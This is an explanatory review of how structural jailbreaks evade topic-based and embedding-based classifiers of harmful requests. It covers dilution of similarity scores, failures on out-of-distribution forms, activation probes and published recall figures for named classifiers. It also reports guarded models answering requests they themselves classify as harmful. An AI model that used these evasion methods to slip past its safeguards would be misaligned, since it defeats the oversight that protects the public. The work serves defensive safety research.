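# Structural jailbreaks and the limits of topic-based classifiers of harmful requests

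## What are topic-based classifiers and structural jailbreaks?

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a large amount of it. Companies now offer these models to the public as assistants that will take on almost any question. The models should not answer some questions, such as how to produce a nerve agent or write ransomware, so developers train them to refuse. Many developers also add a *classifier*, a separate model or component that scores requests, answers or both for harm and can block them. The language model that answers users, and that the classifier protects, is called the *guarded model*.

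A *topic-based classifier* scores a text mainly by the subject it appears to be about. Questions about pathogens score high and questions about gardening score low. This works as long as requests for forbidden help look like they are about the forbidden subject. A *structural jailbreak* targets that assumption by changing how a request for a forbidden answer is organised without changing what it asks for.

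### Why a model that refuses still gets a classifier

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, sorts safeguards by where they act. The first line of defence is in the model itself. Developers filter its training data and train it, partly on sample attacks, to refuse harmful requests. The second line consists of external safeguards that monitor the system while people use it. Developers want these because they can train a model only against failures they have examples of, and attackers keep finding new ones. One crowd-sourcing effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Engineers use the term *defence in depth* for combining several independent layers of safeguards so that some still work when one fails.

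In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on a version of its own model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without classifiers. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. The prompts included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the 86% figure applies to determined attackers and is a poor guide to ordinary misuse. The classifiers also increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points, though the rise in refusals was too small to be statistically significant in the sample.

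A small separate detector is also more practical because an operator can update it far more often than a frontier model. Retraining a frontier model takes so much time and money that its refusals often lag months behind the latest attacks, as Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) point out in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*. Their detector, trained on one month of data from 2023, missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When they retrained it every week on labels it had produced itself, the overall share of misses fell from about 4% to 0.3%, with the detector set to wrongly flag one harmless request in a thousand. Those figures are for attackers who do not know about the detector and do not adapt to it.

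A developer can place a classifier on the request, on the answer, on the two together, or inside the guarded model. A classifier on the request can stop an exchange before the model writes anything, but it has to estimate from the request alone what the answer would contain. A classifier on the answer can check the actual content, but it doesn't see the request, which some answers depend on for their meaning. Anthropic's 2025 system had one classifier in each of these two positions. An *exchange classifier* reads the answer together with the request; *Constitutional Classifiers++* added one to Anthropic's system in January 2026. An *activation probe* is a small classifier inside the guarded model that reads its internal states, the numbers the model computes while it processes a text. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, the probe needs very little extra computation. Anthropic's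 *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a *cascade*, in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a classifier that uses more computation.

### Threshold, recall and false positives

A classifier of this sort gives each text *x* a score *s*(*x*). The operator picks a *threshold* τ, and the classifier flags the text when *s*(*x*) > τ. Two rates describe how well it does. *Recall* is the share of harmful requests it flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless requests it flags. The counts below are invented, for a day with 100 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests.

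| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%, and the false positive rate is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. Even with this low false positive rate, more than half of the 180 flagged requests are harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common. Raising the threshold τ would flag fewer harmless requests but miss more harmful ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. Improving both rates at once requires better scores, not a different threshold.

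If a service receives a million harmless requests a day, a false positive rate of 1% would wrongly block 10,000 of them. Piet and colleagues therefore require an extremely low rate and evaluate their detector at 0.1%. Researchers usually compare classifiers' recall at a fixed false positive rate, since otherwise a classifier could achieve high recall by flagging nearly everything. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) set each classifier's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from a collection of real conversations.

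Recall can overstate how much a classifier helps, because it counts flagged requests that the guarded model would have refused anyway. In Karne's study, Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, received 647 harmful requests from three public test sets, eight times each. It complied at least once on 60 of them. A classifier that flagged the other 587 and missed all 60 would have a recall of 91% but would have prevented no harmful responses, because the model refused the 587 flagged requests in all eight trials.

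### Topic, intent and harm

A classifier of harmful requests might be judging any of three things. The *topic* is the subject a text appears to be about, the *intent* is what its author wants to achieve, and the *harm* is the damage an answer would do. A request can be concerning in one of these respects but not in another. Often, though, it is concerning in all three or in none, so a classifier that measures only one can score well on a test.

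Suppose a household assistant has one rule: Anna must not find out about her surprise party on Saturday. Anna asks for ideas for a colleague's leaving party. Her question matches the topic of the rule, but she isn't trying to uncover the secret and the answer wouldn't reveal it. Later she becomes suspicious and asks whether the living room is free on Saturday evening. She doesn't mention a party, but she is trying to find out, and a truthful answer would tell her. If she instead asks what her friends did for her last birthday, she has the same intent, but the answer wouldn't give the surprise away. Or she might suspect nothing and ask to see the week's shopping list, where forty candles and a banner would spoil the surprise by accident. A check for mentions of parties would block the question about the colleague's party and allow the requests about the living room and the shopping list.

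Existing classifiers differ in how much weight their policies give to topic. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which documents a family of classifiers built on Alibaba's Qwen models, says the classifier should identify requests that "raise potentially harmful topics" or try to elicit an unsafe response, and flag answers that deliver harmful information or advice. The policy thus relies more on topic for requests and more on harm for answers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes another open classifier for requests, starts from the opposite principle, that sensitive vocabulary is not enough evidence of harm and the verdict should follow the user's intent. Only tests can show whether a given classifier meets that design goal, since a model trained on labelled examples may have learned to rely on vocabulary even if its designers didn't intend it to.

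The advantage of judging topic is that almost every word of a text gives evidence of it, so even a small, fast program can estimate it. One common method, *similarity-based detection*, flags a text when its *embedding* is close to those of known harmful texts. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Topic and harm also nearly coincide in some fields, such as nerve agents, where few members of the public need detailed help. In other fields, topic is a less reliable guide to harm. Anthropic's written rules for its 2025 classifiers, for example, allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas.

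A request's intent would be more useful to know than its topic, but it is much harder to establish. For *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked people to read 1,275 difficult prompts, write down what each prompt's writer was trying to achieve, and label the prompt as safe or harmful. On prompts labelled by more than one annotator, agreement on the safe-or-harmful label had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators' labels matched those in the source dataset for only 72% of the prompts. The prompts were chosen because an earlier classifier had given them a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65, so people presumably agree more on ordinary traffic. But the hard cases are the ones that matter here, and a classifier cannot be much more accurate on them than the labels used to check it. Trying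 to identify intent still seems worthwhile, because classifiers that Ferrao and colleagues trained to state the user's goal before giving a verdict had the best average results of all the systems they compared on five outside test sets.

A *dual-use request* is one whose answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. A student and a criminal may send it in identical words, so even a perfect reader could not tell which of them wrote it. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, an account of how the company trained GPT-5, gives this as the reason for a change of method. OpenAI had trained earlier models to judge the request and then either comply in full or refuse outright. In the research paper behind that account, also titled *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) call such training brittle when a prompt obscures the user's intent.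 The new method judges the output instead. It penalises answers that break the safety policy, with larger penalties for worse breaches, and rewards the rest for being helpful. It trains the guarded model and involves no separate classifier, but it rests on the same observation that the harm lies in what the user receives, which is easier to examine than the user's intent.

### Template, payload and structure

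A *jailbreak* is an input designed to get past a system's safeguards and obtain content the system would otherwise withhold. Developers look for jailbreaks by *red-teaming*, which means making authorised attempts to defeat a safeguard to find its weaknesses.

Piet and colleagues divide a malicious prompt into two parts. The *payload* is the harmful question or instruction, and the *exploit* is the text around it, crafted to defeat the safeguards. They call a prompt with its payload left blank a *template*, and anyone with a working template can insert another payload. The most worrying kind is a *universal jailbreak*, one strategy that gets past the safeguards on most forbidden questions in a domain. Someone who finds one doesn't have to start again with each question, and can share it with people who could never have found it themselves.

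The division gives a defender two things to detect, the template and the payload. A classifier can learn to recognise templates, much as antivirus software recognises known malicious programs. In the 2023 data that Piet and colleagues gathered, the universal templates changed slowly enough for this to work. A classifier can instead look for the payload, which is in effect what a topic-based classifier does when it responds to a forbidden subject anywhere in the text. A defender can often separate the two, and a small language model the researchers used did so correctly 95% of the time. But their notation treats a malicious prompt as an exploit joined to a payload, which assumes that the payload arrives in one piece. If someone has reorganised the payload itself, there may be no single passage to extract and compare with known harmful questions.

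That possibility sets structural jailbreaks apart from two more familiar kinds of disguise. The simpler one is a change of *wording*, which leaves the request itself the same. Karne wrote each of the 647 requests at three levels of explicitness (how plainly a text states its purpose), from indirect to blunt, and had both language models and human annotators confirm that the intent had not changed. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta that reads only the text of the request, flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones at the same threshold. The guarded model answered 12 of the blunt versions and 340 of the indirect ones. Since all three versions of each request had the same aim, the classifier must have been scoring something else, and Karne's further experiments point to explicitness. Activation probes, which read the guarded model's internal states rather than the text,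 showed the same pattern.

A change of *framing* puts the request in a situation that seems to excuse it, such as a story, a role for the model to play or an educational purpose. It changes the apparent reason for asking but often leaves the subject visible, so it works mainly against a model or classifier that tries to judge intent.

A change of *structure* alters how a request is divided into parts, what form the parts take, or whether they arrive together. A *restructured request* is one that someone has changed in this way without changing its purpose. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* defines the underlying weakness as a failure of safety to generalise over structure "despite semantic equivalence". It found that AI systems' vulnerability to the same content differed when the content came over several turns of conversation, or in several images, rather than all at once. *StructuralSleight*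 (2024) had already treated jailbreaks that depend on the organisation of a text as a separate class. *StructTransform* (2025) reported that safety training which carries over to new phrasings of a request does not carry over in the same way to new structures.

The three overlap. A long story can be both a frame and a rearrangement, and *HaloGuard 1.0* lists role-play and format changes together as surface transformations that should not keep a classifier from recognizing the underlying request. What matters for a topic-based classifier is how much of the forbidden subject remains visible after the change. Framing may leave all of it visible, while restructuring can leave very little.

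### A classifier against bread

As a harmless example, suppose a cooking website runs an assistant that isn't allowed to help anyone bake bread. The company has trained the guarded model to decline such requests, and has put a topic-based classifier in front of it that scores every request by how much it looks like a question about baking bread.

A visitor asks how long to knead the dough for a white loaf. The request scores far above the threshold, so the classifier blocks it, as the company intended. Then a pupil asks why the price of bread led to riots in eighteenth-century Paris. This request is also about bread, so the classifier will block it if the threshold is low. That would be a false positive, because no answer would help anyone bake. Another visitor asks how to keep yeast alive in the fridge. This is a dual-use request, because brewers need to know it as much as bakers do, and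 nothing in the text shows which of them is asking.

Suppose a visitor knows about the rule and still wants a loaf. She might change the wording, asking for something to put cheese on instead of "bread". She might change the framing by saying that she is writing a novel about a village baker, though this leaves flour, dough and oven in the text for the classifier to find. Or she might use a structural jailbreak, reorganising the request so that no part looks like a question about bread on its own, but the answers together would still give her a loaf. The request to bake bread is the jailbreak's payload.

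In this last case the score is low, and it may be a correct measure of topic, since the text the classifier receives does not look like a text about bread. How far the score falls depends on how the classifier computes it. A check on the guarded model's answer could still catch the recipe, if it can recognise one in whatever form the model returns it.

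## How is a similarity score computed, and why does restructuring a request lower it?

Similarity-based detection works in two stages. An *encoder*, a small language model, turns the request into an embedding, and a decision rule computes a score from the embedding alone. Restructuring a request can defeat the classifier at either stage. The encoder may leave the evidence of harm out of the embedding, or the embedding may contain the evidence but the rule may have learned to rely on other features.

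### From text to embedding to score

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent classifier of this kind. Its encoder has 33 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the models it is meant to protect have billions. The encoder splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. The paper says the encoder then averages these into one vector of 384 numbers and rescales it to a length of 1. After rescaling, vectors differ only in direction, so a long text and a short one on the same subject can have nearly the same embedding.

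The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings *u* and *v* is their *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Here *u* · *v* is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. |*u*| is the length of *u*. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If both vectors have length 1, the cosine equals the dot product.

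The simplest decision rule computes the cosine between a new request and each stored example of a harmful request, and takes the highest value as the score. Suppose the cooking website from the earlier example stores two questions about bread, and its embeddings have two numbers instead of 384. The stored embeddings are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and a visitor's request has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The cosines are 0.8 and 0.96, so the score is 0.96, and a classifier with a threshold of 0.6 flags the request. The operator can extend the classifier in seconds by storing another example. But a request whose embedding is far from every stored one gets a low score, however harmful the request is.

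A trained rule uses harmless examples as well as harmful ones. Ahmed and colleagues tried seven such rules. One of them, *k-nearest neighbours*, finds the five training texts closest to the request and goes by how many of those are harmful. Another, *logistic regression*, learns a weight for each of the 384 numbers and computes

*z* = *w* · *x* + *b*,  *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

where *x* is the embedding, *w* the list of weights, *b* a constant and *p* the estimated probability that the request is harmful. The classifier blocks the request when *p* reaches the threshold, which Ahmed and colleagues set at 0.25 by default. A rule like this can learn that the pupil's question about bread riots belongs with the harmless texts even though it is close to questions about baking, provided that the encoder puts the two in different places.

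A language model fine-tuned as a classifier, such as the Llama Guard models, has no separate stages. Developers take a model that can already follow text and train it further on labelled requests until it answers "safe" or "unsafe". The probability it gives to "unsafe" can serve as the score. It also reduces the request to a vector before it answers, but training to detect harm has shaped every layer that produces the vector, whereas the encoder in a similarity-based classifier learned a general measure of similarity and usually stays fixed. A fine-tuned model can in principle learn how the parts of a request affect one another's meaning. It takes longer to run, however. Ahmed and colleagues report 255 milliseconds per request for Llama Guard 2 and about 38 for the fastest version of their own classifier.

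### Dilution by averaging

The effect of restructuring is easiest to see if the embedding really is a plain average. Imagine an embedding with two dimensions, one for the forbidden topic and one for everything unrelated to it. A text entirely on the topic has the embedding (1, 0), and an unrelated text has (0, 1). If a share *f* of a text is on the topic and the rest is unrelated, the average is (*f*, 1 − *f*), and its cosine with the topic is

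*f* / √(*f*² + (1 − *f*)²)

| Share of the text on the topic | Cosine with the topic | Flagged at a threshold of 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | yes |
| 80% | 0.97 | yes |
| 50% | 0.71 | yes |
| 30% | 0.39 | no |
| 20% | 0.24 | no |
| 10% | 0.11 | no |

As the fraction *f* of on-topic content falls, the score barely changes at first and then drops quickly. With a threshold of 0.6, the classifier misses any text in which *f* is below 3/7, or about 43%. The restructured text still contains the full request for help, and the guarded model can still answer it.

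An operator could lower the threshold to 0.2 to catch the text with a fifth of its content on bread, but this would also catch a travel guide to Paris with a fifth of its content on bakeries. The two texts get the same score because the average measures how much of a text is about bread, but not the purpose of the bread passage.

Unrelated texts needn't be at right angles to the topic in practice, because all requests to an assistant have something in common. If unrelated material has a cosine of 0.5 with the topic, the same calculation gives 0.87 for a text that is half on the topic and 0.65 for a text that is one-fifth on it. A threshold of 0.6 would catch both diluted texts, but it is only slightly above the 0.5 that unrelated material scores, and harmless texts vary enough that many would cross it.

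Dilution also affects trained rules. In logistic regression, averaging the embeddings averages the values of *z* (leaving aside the rescaling to length 1). For example, if a passage about baking bread has *z* = 4 (*p* = 0.98) and an unrelated passage has *z* = −4 (*p* = 0.02), a text made of equal parts of each has *z* = 0 and *p* = 0.5. If only a fifth of the text is about bread, *z* = −2.4 and *p* = 0.08, which is below the default threshold of 0.25.

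Real encoders do more than average token vectors, even when averaging is their last step. Several layers of *attention* first update each token's vector using the vectors of other tokens, so the vector for "dough" in a recipe differs from the vector for "dough" in a remark about money. Training also gives some parts of a text more influence than others, so the share *f* doesn't correspond to a word count.

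Ahmed and colleagues argue that pooling the tokens protects the classifier against meaningless additions, because the harmful instruction still dominates the embedding. When a request was set inside a harmless-looking structure, they argue, the surrounding material carried meaning of its own and drew the embedding towards a region between the harmful and harmless clusters. For one family of such requests, the mean estimated probability of harm was only 0.05. This explanation is their interpretation of the scores, since they did not vary the amount of surrounding text and measure how the embedding moved. But it fits the two-dimensional picture, with the correction that competing meaning, not length, dilutes a request.

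### Scoring each segment separately

A classifier can counter plain dilution by splitting the text into segments, scoring each one, and flagging the text if any segment crosses the threshold. A paragraph about kneading then gets its full score no matter what surrounds it, but this method also produces more false positives.

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless segments. A harmless text of 20 segments gets through only if all 20 do. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one segment triggers a flag is

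1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.0198

or about 2%, twenty times the rate for a single segment. To bring the rate for whole texts back to 0.1%, the operator would have to reduce the rate per segment to about 0.005%, or one in 20,000, and the higher threshold this requires would let more harmful segments through. Segments of one text resemble each other, so their errors are not fully independent and the true figure for the text will lie somewhere between 0.1% and 2%. It still grows with length, and long documents are ordinary traffic for an assistant.

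Cutting also removes context. A line that a historian quotes to discuss it may look like a request on its own, and a step that is alarming only because of the step before it may look harmless.

Scoring each part separately and taking the maximum doesn't help when no single part is on the topic. The visitor in the earlier example reorganised her request so that none of its parts looked like a question about bread. If the highest cosine similarity between any part and the stored questions is 0.3, the request scores only 0.3. The request is about bread because of how its parts relate to each other, and scoring them separately leaves that out.

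### Meaning that takes work to find

In that case the text leaves the topic for the reader to work out, rather than diluting it. The phrase "seventeen times twenty-three" equals 391, but a reader has to multiply to find that out. An encoder will probably place the phrase near other multiplications, and nothing in particular would place it near mentions of 391, because the embedding represents the text as written.

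A guarded model can do that work because it has many more layers than a small encoder and can write out intermediate results and build on them before it answers. The encoder makes only one short pass over the text. When a request states its subject only indirectly, through a task that the guarded model will carry out, the classifier therefore scores the task instead of the underlying request that the model goes on to answer.

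A developer can make up for some of the encoder's limits by processing text before encoding it. Ahmed and colleagues found that their encoder treats a particular kind of disguised passage as harmless, so their system first checks for such passages and converts them back to plain language. This works for that one form of disguise, but every other form would need its own check, and the developer would have to think of it before an attacker did.

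### Forms absent from the training data

A classifier can also fail on a request that states its subject openly, if the request takes a form that was missing from the training examples. This happens because the classifier learns to use whatever separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones, which may be something other than harm.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested this on activation probes, which classify a prompt from a language model's internal state at the end of it. That state is a kind of embedding, so the results bear on trained rules over embeddings in general. They trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. The probes were over 98% accurate on unseen prompts from the same collections. On two other well-known collections of harmful prompts, they detected between 0% and 43% of the prompts, depending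 on the model and the training set.

Further experiments showed that the probes were responding to trigger words and to phrasing typical of the harmful collection, and a restructured request may have neither. A classifier that only counted words and short word sequences did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar collections, mostly scoring above 95%. Wang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite harmful prompts so that the grammar stayed the same but the subject became harmless. One became a question about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When the researchers had these prompts paraphrased into a different style, the probes passed at least 83% of those tested. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that use alarming words in an innocent sense.

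These experiments are a harsh test, because when each class comes from a single source, a probe can succeed by learning to tell the sources apart. Ahmed and colleagues trained under similar conditions, with all 13,000 harmful examples from one collection and the 13,000 harmless ones from another. Training on more varied data works better. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites earlier work by Fomin that measured a loss of 8 to 16 points of *AUC* on collections held out of training. AUC is the percent chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. That loss is serious but far smaller than a fall to zero, partly because the measures differ. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while Wang and colleagues' accuracy depends on a fixed threshold, and a threshold set on one collection can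 be badly wrong for another even when the order is good.

The idea behind these results predates the experiments. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) identified *mismatched generalisation* as one reason safety-trained models still gave forbidden answers. A language model first learns from a large and varied body of text, and its developers then train it to refuse harmful requests using a much smaller and narrower set of examples. The model therefore acquires many abilities that the safety training doesn't cover. If a request arrives in a form the model learned to handle in the first stage but never met in the second, the model can interpret the request but hasn't learned to refuse it, so it answers.

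Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, the leading models of early 2023, on 32 harmful prompts drawn mostly from the developers' own red-teaming. For every prompt and model, at least one of their methods worked, even though the developers had trained the models against similar prompts. Those models are long out of date, but *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the explanation a prominent hypothesis and tries to refine it by examining which domains of language each stage of training covered.

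Wei and colleagues were writing about the guarded model's own refusals, but their argument applies to a separate classifier with little change. The mismatch may well be worse there, because the classifier's developers also have to choose its training examples in advance and a small encoder has been trained on less text.

### A guarded model more able than its classifier

Varied training data cannot help a classifier that is unable to understand a request at all. For this reason, Wei and colleagues argued for *safety-capability parity*, meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a less capable filter may miss a threat that the model understands. When they wrote requests in one unusual form, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them, and 91% of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 did understand, and gave the forbidden answer about a third of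 the time. A filter with GPT-3.5 Turbo's abilities, screening requests for GPT-4, would have failed to understand most of these requests. Improving the guarded model can therefore make an unchanged filter less effective.

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested filters, which Wei and colleagues had not done. It compared commercial and open-source classifiers with general language models that were asked whether a request was harmful. The general models did better overall. Several specialised classifiers recognised known jailbreak patterns but missed harmful content in unfamiliar formats, and two of them also missed nearly all plainly worded harmful questions. One, LLM Guard, flagged no more than 3.3% of such questions in any of eleven categories of harm. Those systems had evidently learned to recognise attack templates and did not detect harmful content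 presented without one.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a larger successor to the study by Mariaccia and colleagues, complicates the earlier conclusion that detection requires general ability. It evaluated 33 systems from 17 developers. On plainly harmful content, the best specialised classifiers now matched the best general models, with both flagging 93% to 96%. On jailbreaks, the general models kept an advantage, with higher median detection on three of four test sets and fewer false alarms. Within a single family of models, however, the more capable models mainly raised fewer false alarms rather than detecting more.

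The two studies support the claim that a classifier needs enough ability to understand the forms that the guarded model understands, but not that it must match the model's overall ability. General language models have more of this ability than small specialised ones. Beyond that point, extra ability seems to improve precision more than recall. Neither study separates restructured requests from other jailbreaks or settles whether a weaker filter must always miss something, which other researchers have tried to prove mathematically.

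### A limit on any rule that uses the embedding

For a fixed encoder, we can state exactly how well the best possible rule could do using the *total variation distance* (TV) between the embeddings of the harmful and harmless texts that reach a classifier. TV is the largest difference between the share of harmful embeddings and the share of harmless embeddings that fall in any one region. It is 0 if the two groups are distributed identically and 1 if they do not overlap.

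Any rule amounts to choosing a region *A* and flagging the texts whose embeddings fall inside it. Write *P*(*A*) for the share of harmful texts in the region, which is the rule's recall, and *Q*(*A*) for the share of harmless texts there, which is its false positive rate. The rule misses 1 − *P*(*A*) of the harmful texts and wrongly flags *Q*(*A*) of the harmless ones. With equal numbers of each, its overall error is

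½ [1 − *P*(*A*) + *Q*(*A*)] = ½ [1 − (*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*))] ≥ (1 − TV) / 2

because no region can make *P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*) larger than TV. Suppose that the best region contains 60% of the harmful texts and 40% of the harmless ones, so that TV = 0.2. Then every rule errs on at least (1 − 0.2) / 2 = 40% of texts. Tossing a coin would err on 50%.

By the same inequality, recall can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV, regardless of how common harmful texts are. If TV = 0.2, an operator who tolerates false positives on 0.1% of harmless texts can catch at most 20.1% of the harmful ones. No change made after the encoder can raise this limit, including more training examples, a better rule or a different threshold.

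Restructuring harmful requests changes where their embeddings lie. Plainly worded harmful requests may form a cluster of their own, with TV close to 1. The hypothetical classifier's 80% recall and 1% false positive rate, for instance, imply that TV was at least 0.79 for the texts it was tested on. If attackers then rewrite their requests so that the embeddings lie among those of recipes and homework questions, TV falls, and the 0.79 bound no longer applies because it holds only for the texts tested.

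A better encoder can raise TV by keeping differences between texts that the old one discarded, but it can't separate identical texts. When a student and a criminal send the same words, any encoder that sees only those words will give them the same embedding. A restructured request, however, usually does differ from a harmless one in ways that a sufficiently able reader could find, and in those cases TV is low because the encoder discards those differences.

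### Whether the guarded model represents the request as harmful

The guarded model understands a restructured request well enough to answer it, so its internal states should contain more information than a small encoder's embedding, but they may not mark the request as harmful. In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined whether they do in five open models from the Llama and Vicuna families, each with at most 13 billion parameters. They took harmful prompts from a public collection and had GPT-4 alter each one slightly to make it harmless, for example by changing a question about stealing personal information into one about protecting it. Then they trained probes on each layer of the model to distinguish the harmful prompts from the harmless versions.

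On plain prompts, the probes were nearly 99% accurate from about the tenth layer of Llama-2-7b onwards. He and colleagues then applied them to successful jailbreaks of seven kinds. In the early layers, the probes classified most of these as safe. By the final layers, they tended to classify prompts found by automatic search as harmful, but they classified prompts made by rebuilding the request with fixed rules as safe in every layer. The researchers concluded that jailbreaks work by making the model represent harmful requests as safe, and that some do so completely. If that were right, looking for signs of harm inside the guarded model would be of little use against restructured requests.

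The later paper *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) disputes this interpretation. It compared two positions in the input, the end of the user's instruction and the end of the whole input, after the markers that close the user's turn. At the first position, prompts clustered by whether they were harmful, and at the second, by whether the model was about to refuse. Harmful requests that the model answered clustered with harmful prompts at the first position and with acceptable ones at the second.

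An experiment on the models' internal states supports this distinction. Zhao and colleagues gave the model a harmless instruction and asked whether it could cause harm. When they shifted the internal states in the direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts, the model began to answer that it could. When they shifted the states in the direction associated with refusal, the model generally still answered "No". The two directions therefore have different effects on the model's judgment of harm, even though either can make a model refuse an ordinary request.

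*JailbreakLens* took its readings from the last token of each prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that the model mostly represents refusal. When *JailbreakLens* translated the directions of two of its three probes into words, one end gave words of compliance, such as "Sure" and "certain", and the other gave words of refusal, such as "Sorry" and "cannot". Jailbreaks that the probes scored as safer also caused larger shifts in the activity of the components that produce agreement or refusal, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. A reading of "safe" therefore probably often meant only that the model was going to comply.

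*HARC* (2026) also found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in certain layers in five families of models. It suggests that some successful jailbreaks work by suppressing refusal, whether or not the signal of harm is present. Models' responses are consistent with this separation. Mariaccia and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests that it classified as harmful when asked separately, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

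The correction has limits. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasive rewording sometimes did make the model represent the request as harmless. Probes may also be responding to vocabulary, and He and colleagues' pairs, which differ by a few telling words, do not rule this out. David and Fomin improved a probe's ranking of unfamiliar prompts by up to about 4 points of AUC by adding an instruction to classify the input. Telling the model to sort inputs into "A" and "B" worked about as well as naming malicious and benign, and they decline to claim that the probe detects harmfulness. The experiment that shifted internal states is better evidence than any probe's accuracy, because it changed the model's judgement instead of only predicting a label.

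It is still an open question whether the harm signal survives at the end of the instruction in structural jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues tested persuasion, fixed templates and strings of added characters, none of which takes the request apart. The rebuilt requests that read as safe throughout *JailbreakLens* are closer to the structural case, but He and colleagues measured them at the position that mostly reflects refusal. If the signal does survive, an activation probe at the end of the instruction could use information that a small encoder has lost. If the meaning emerges only as the guarded model writes its answer, that probe may find nothing, and a classifier would have to look at the answer.

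## How often do classifiers miss restructured requests in tests?

In published tests, classifiers miss anywhere from about a third to all of the restructured requests. Some of the same classifiers catch more than nine in ten jailbreaks of other kinds, so their average recall is a poor predictor of how well they catch restructured requests.

### Reflex-Guard on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Reflex-Guard, the small similarity-based classifier described earlier, shows the contrast most clearly. Ahmed and colleagues assembled 30,568 prompts and trained seven decision rules on 26,000 of them. By their account, the test set held 2,000 other harmless prompts and 2,568 harmful ones from three collections that they kept out of training. They enlarged the smaller collections by paraphrasing and back-translating the prompts, which turned 100 harmful instructions into 800.

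The best of the seven rules used gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree applies a short series of yes-or-no tests to the 384 numbers in the embedding, and training fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. At the default threshold of 0.25, this rule had a recall of 95.9% and a *precision* (the share of flagged requests that are harmful) of 95.2%. Logistic regression, a simpler rule, reached a recall of 94.7%, so the embeddings of ordinary harmful and harmless prompts must be well separated.

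Ahmed and colleagues then tested the best rule on three attack families that were not in its training data. One adds meaningless strings of characters to a request (token noise), one encodes the request, and one puts it inside a harmless-looking structure.

| Attack family | Prompts | Mean score | Caught at 0.25 | Caught at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added token noise | 60 | 0.79 | 60 | 60 |
| Encoded | 100 | 0.63 | 100 | 100 |
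| Structured | 60 | 0.05 | 0 | 60 |
| All three | 220 | | 160 (73%) | 220 (100%) |

Reflex-Guard misses one whole kind of jailbreak, which is not apparent from its pooled recall of 73%. Pooling the jailbreaks with the 2,568 ordinary harmful prompts would raise recall to 94% and make the gap almost invisible. The result for encoded prompts also depends on the decoding step described earlier. Without that step, the classifier caught 7% of them.

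Sixty prompts is a small sample, but if they are typical of their family, a result of none out of 60 means the true recall at 0.25 is unlikely to be above 5%.

### The cost of a lower threshold

The structured prompts' scores fall within a narrow range. Recall on them is zero at a threshold of 0.07, 33% at 0.06, 58% at 0.05, 75% at 0.04 and 100% at 0.03. As the threshold drops from 0.07 to 0.03, recall on ordinary harmful prompts rises from 96.5% to 98.7%. Ahmed and colleagues report that the lower threshold flags none of the 2,000 harmless test prompts, which all scored 0.027 or less.

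This claim conflicts with their other results. A request that scores below 0.03 also scores below 0.25, so a classifier with no false positives at a threshold of 0.03 has none at 0.25, and its precision at 0.25 must be 100%. Ahmed and colleagues report 95.2%. The classifier caught about 2,463 of the 2,568 harmful prompts in their test set (95.9%), so a precision of 95.2% means it also flagged about 124 of the 2,000 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 6.2%. For the logistic regression version, they report a false positive rate of 5.4%.

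Lowering a threshold can only add false positives, so on the prompts used to calculate that precision figure, the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.03 must be at least as high as at 0.25. How much higher is unknown, but even 5% would be fifty times the false positive rate at which Piet and colleagues evaluated their detector.

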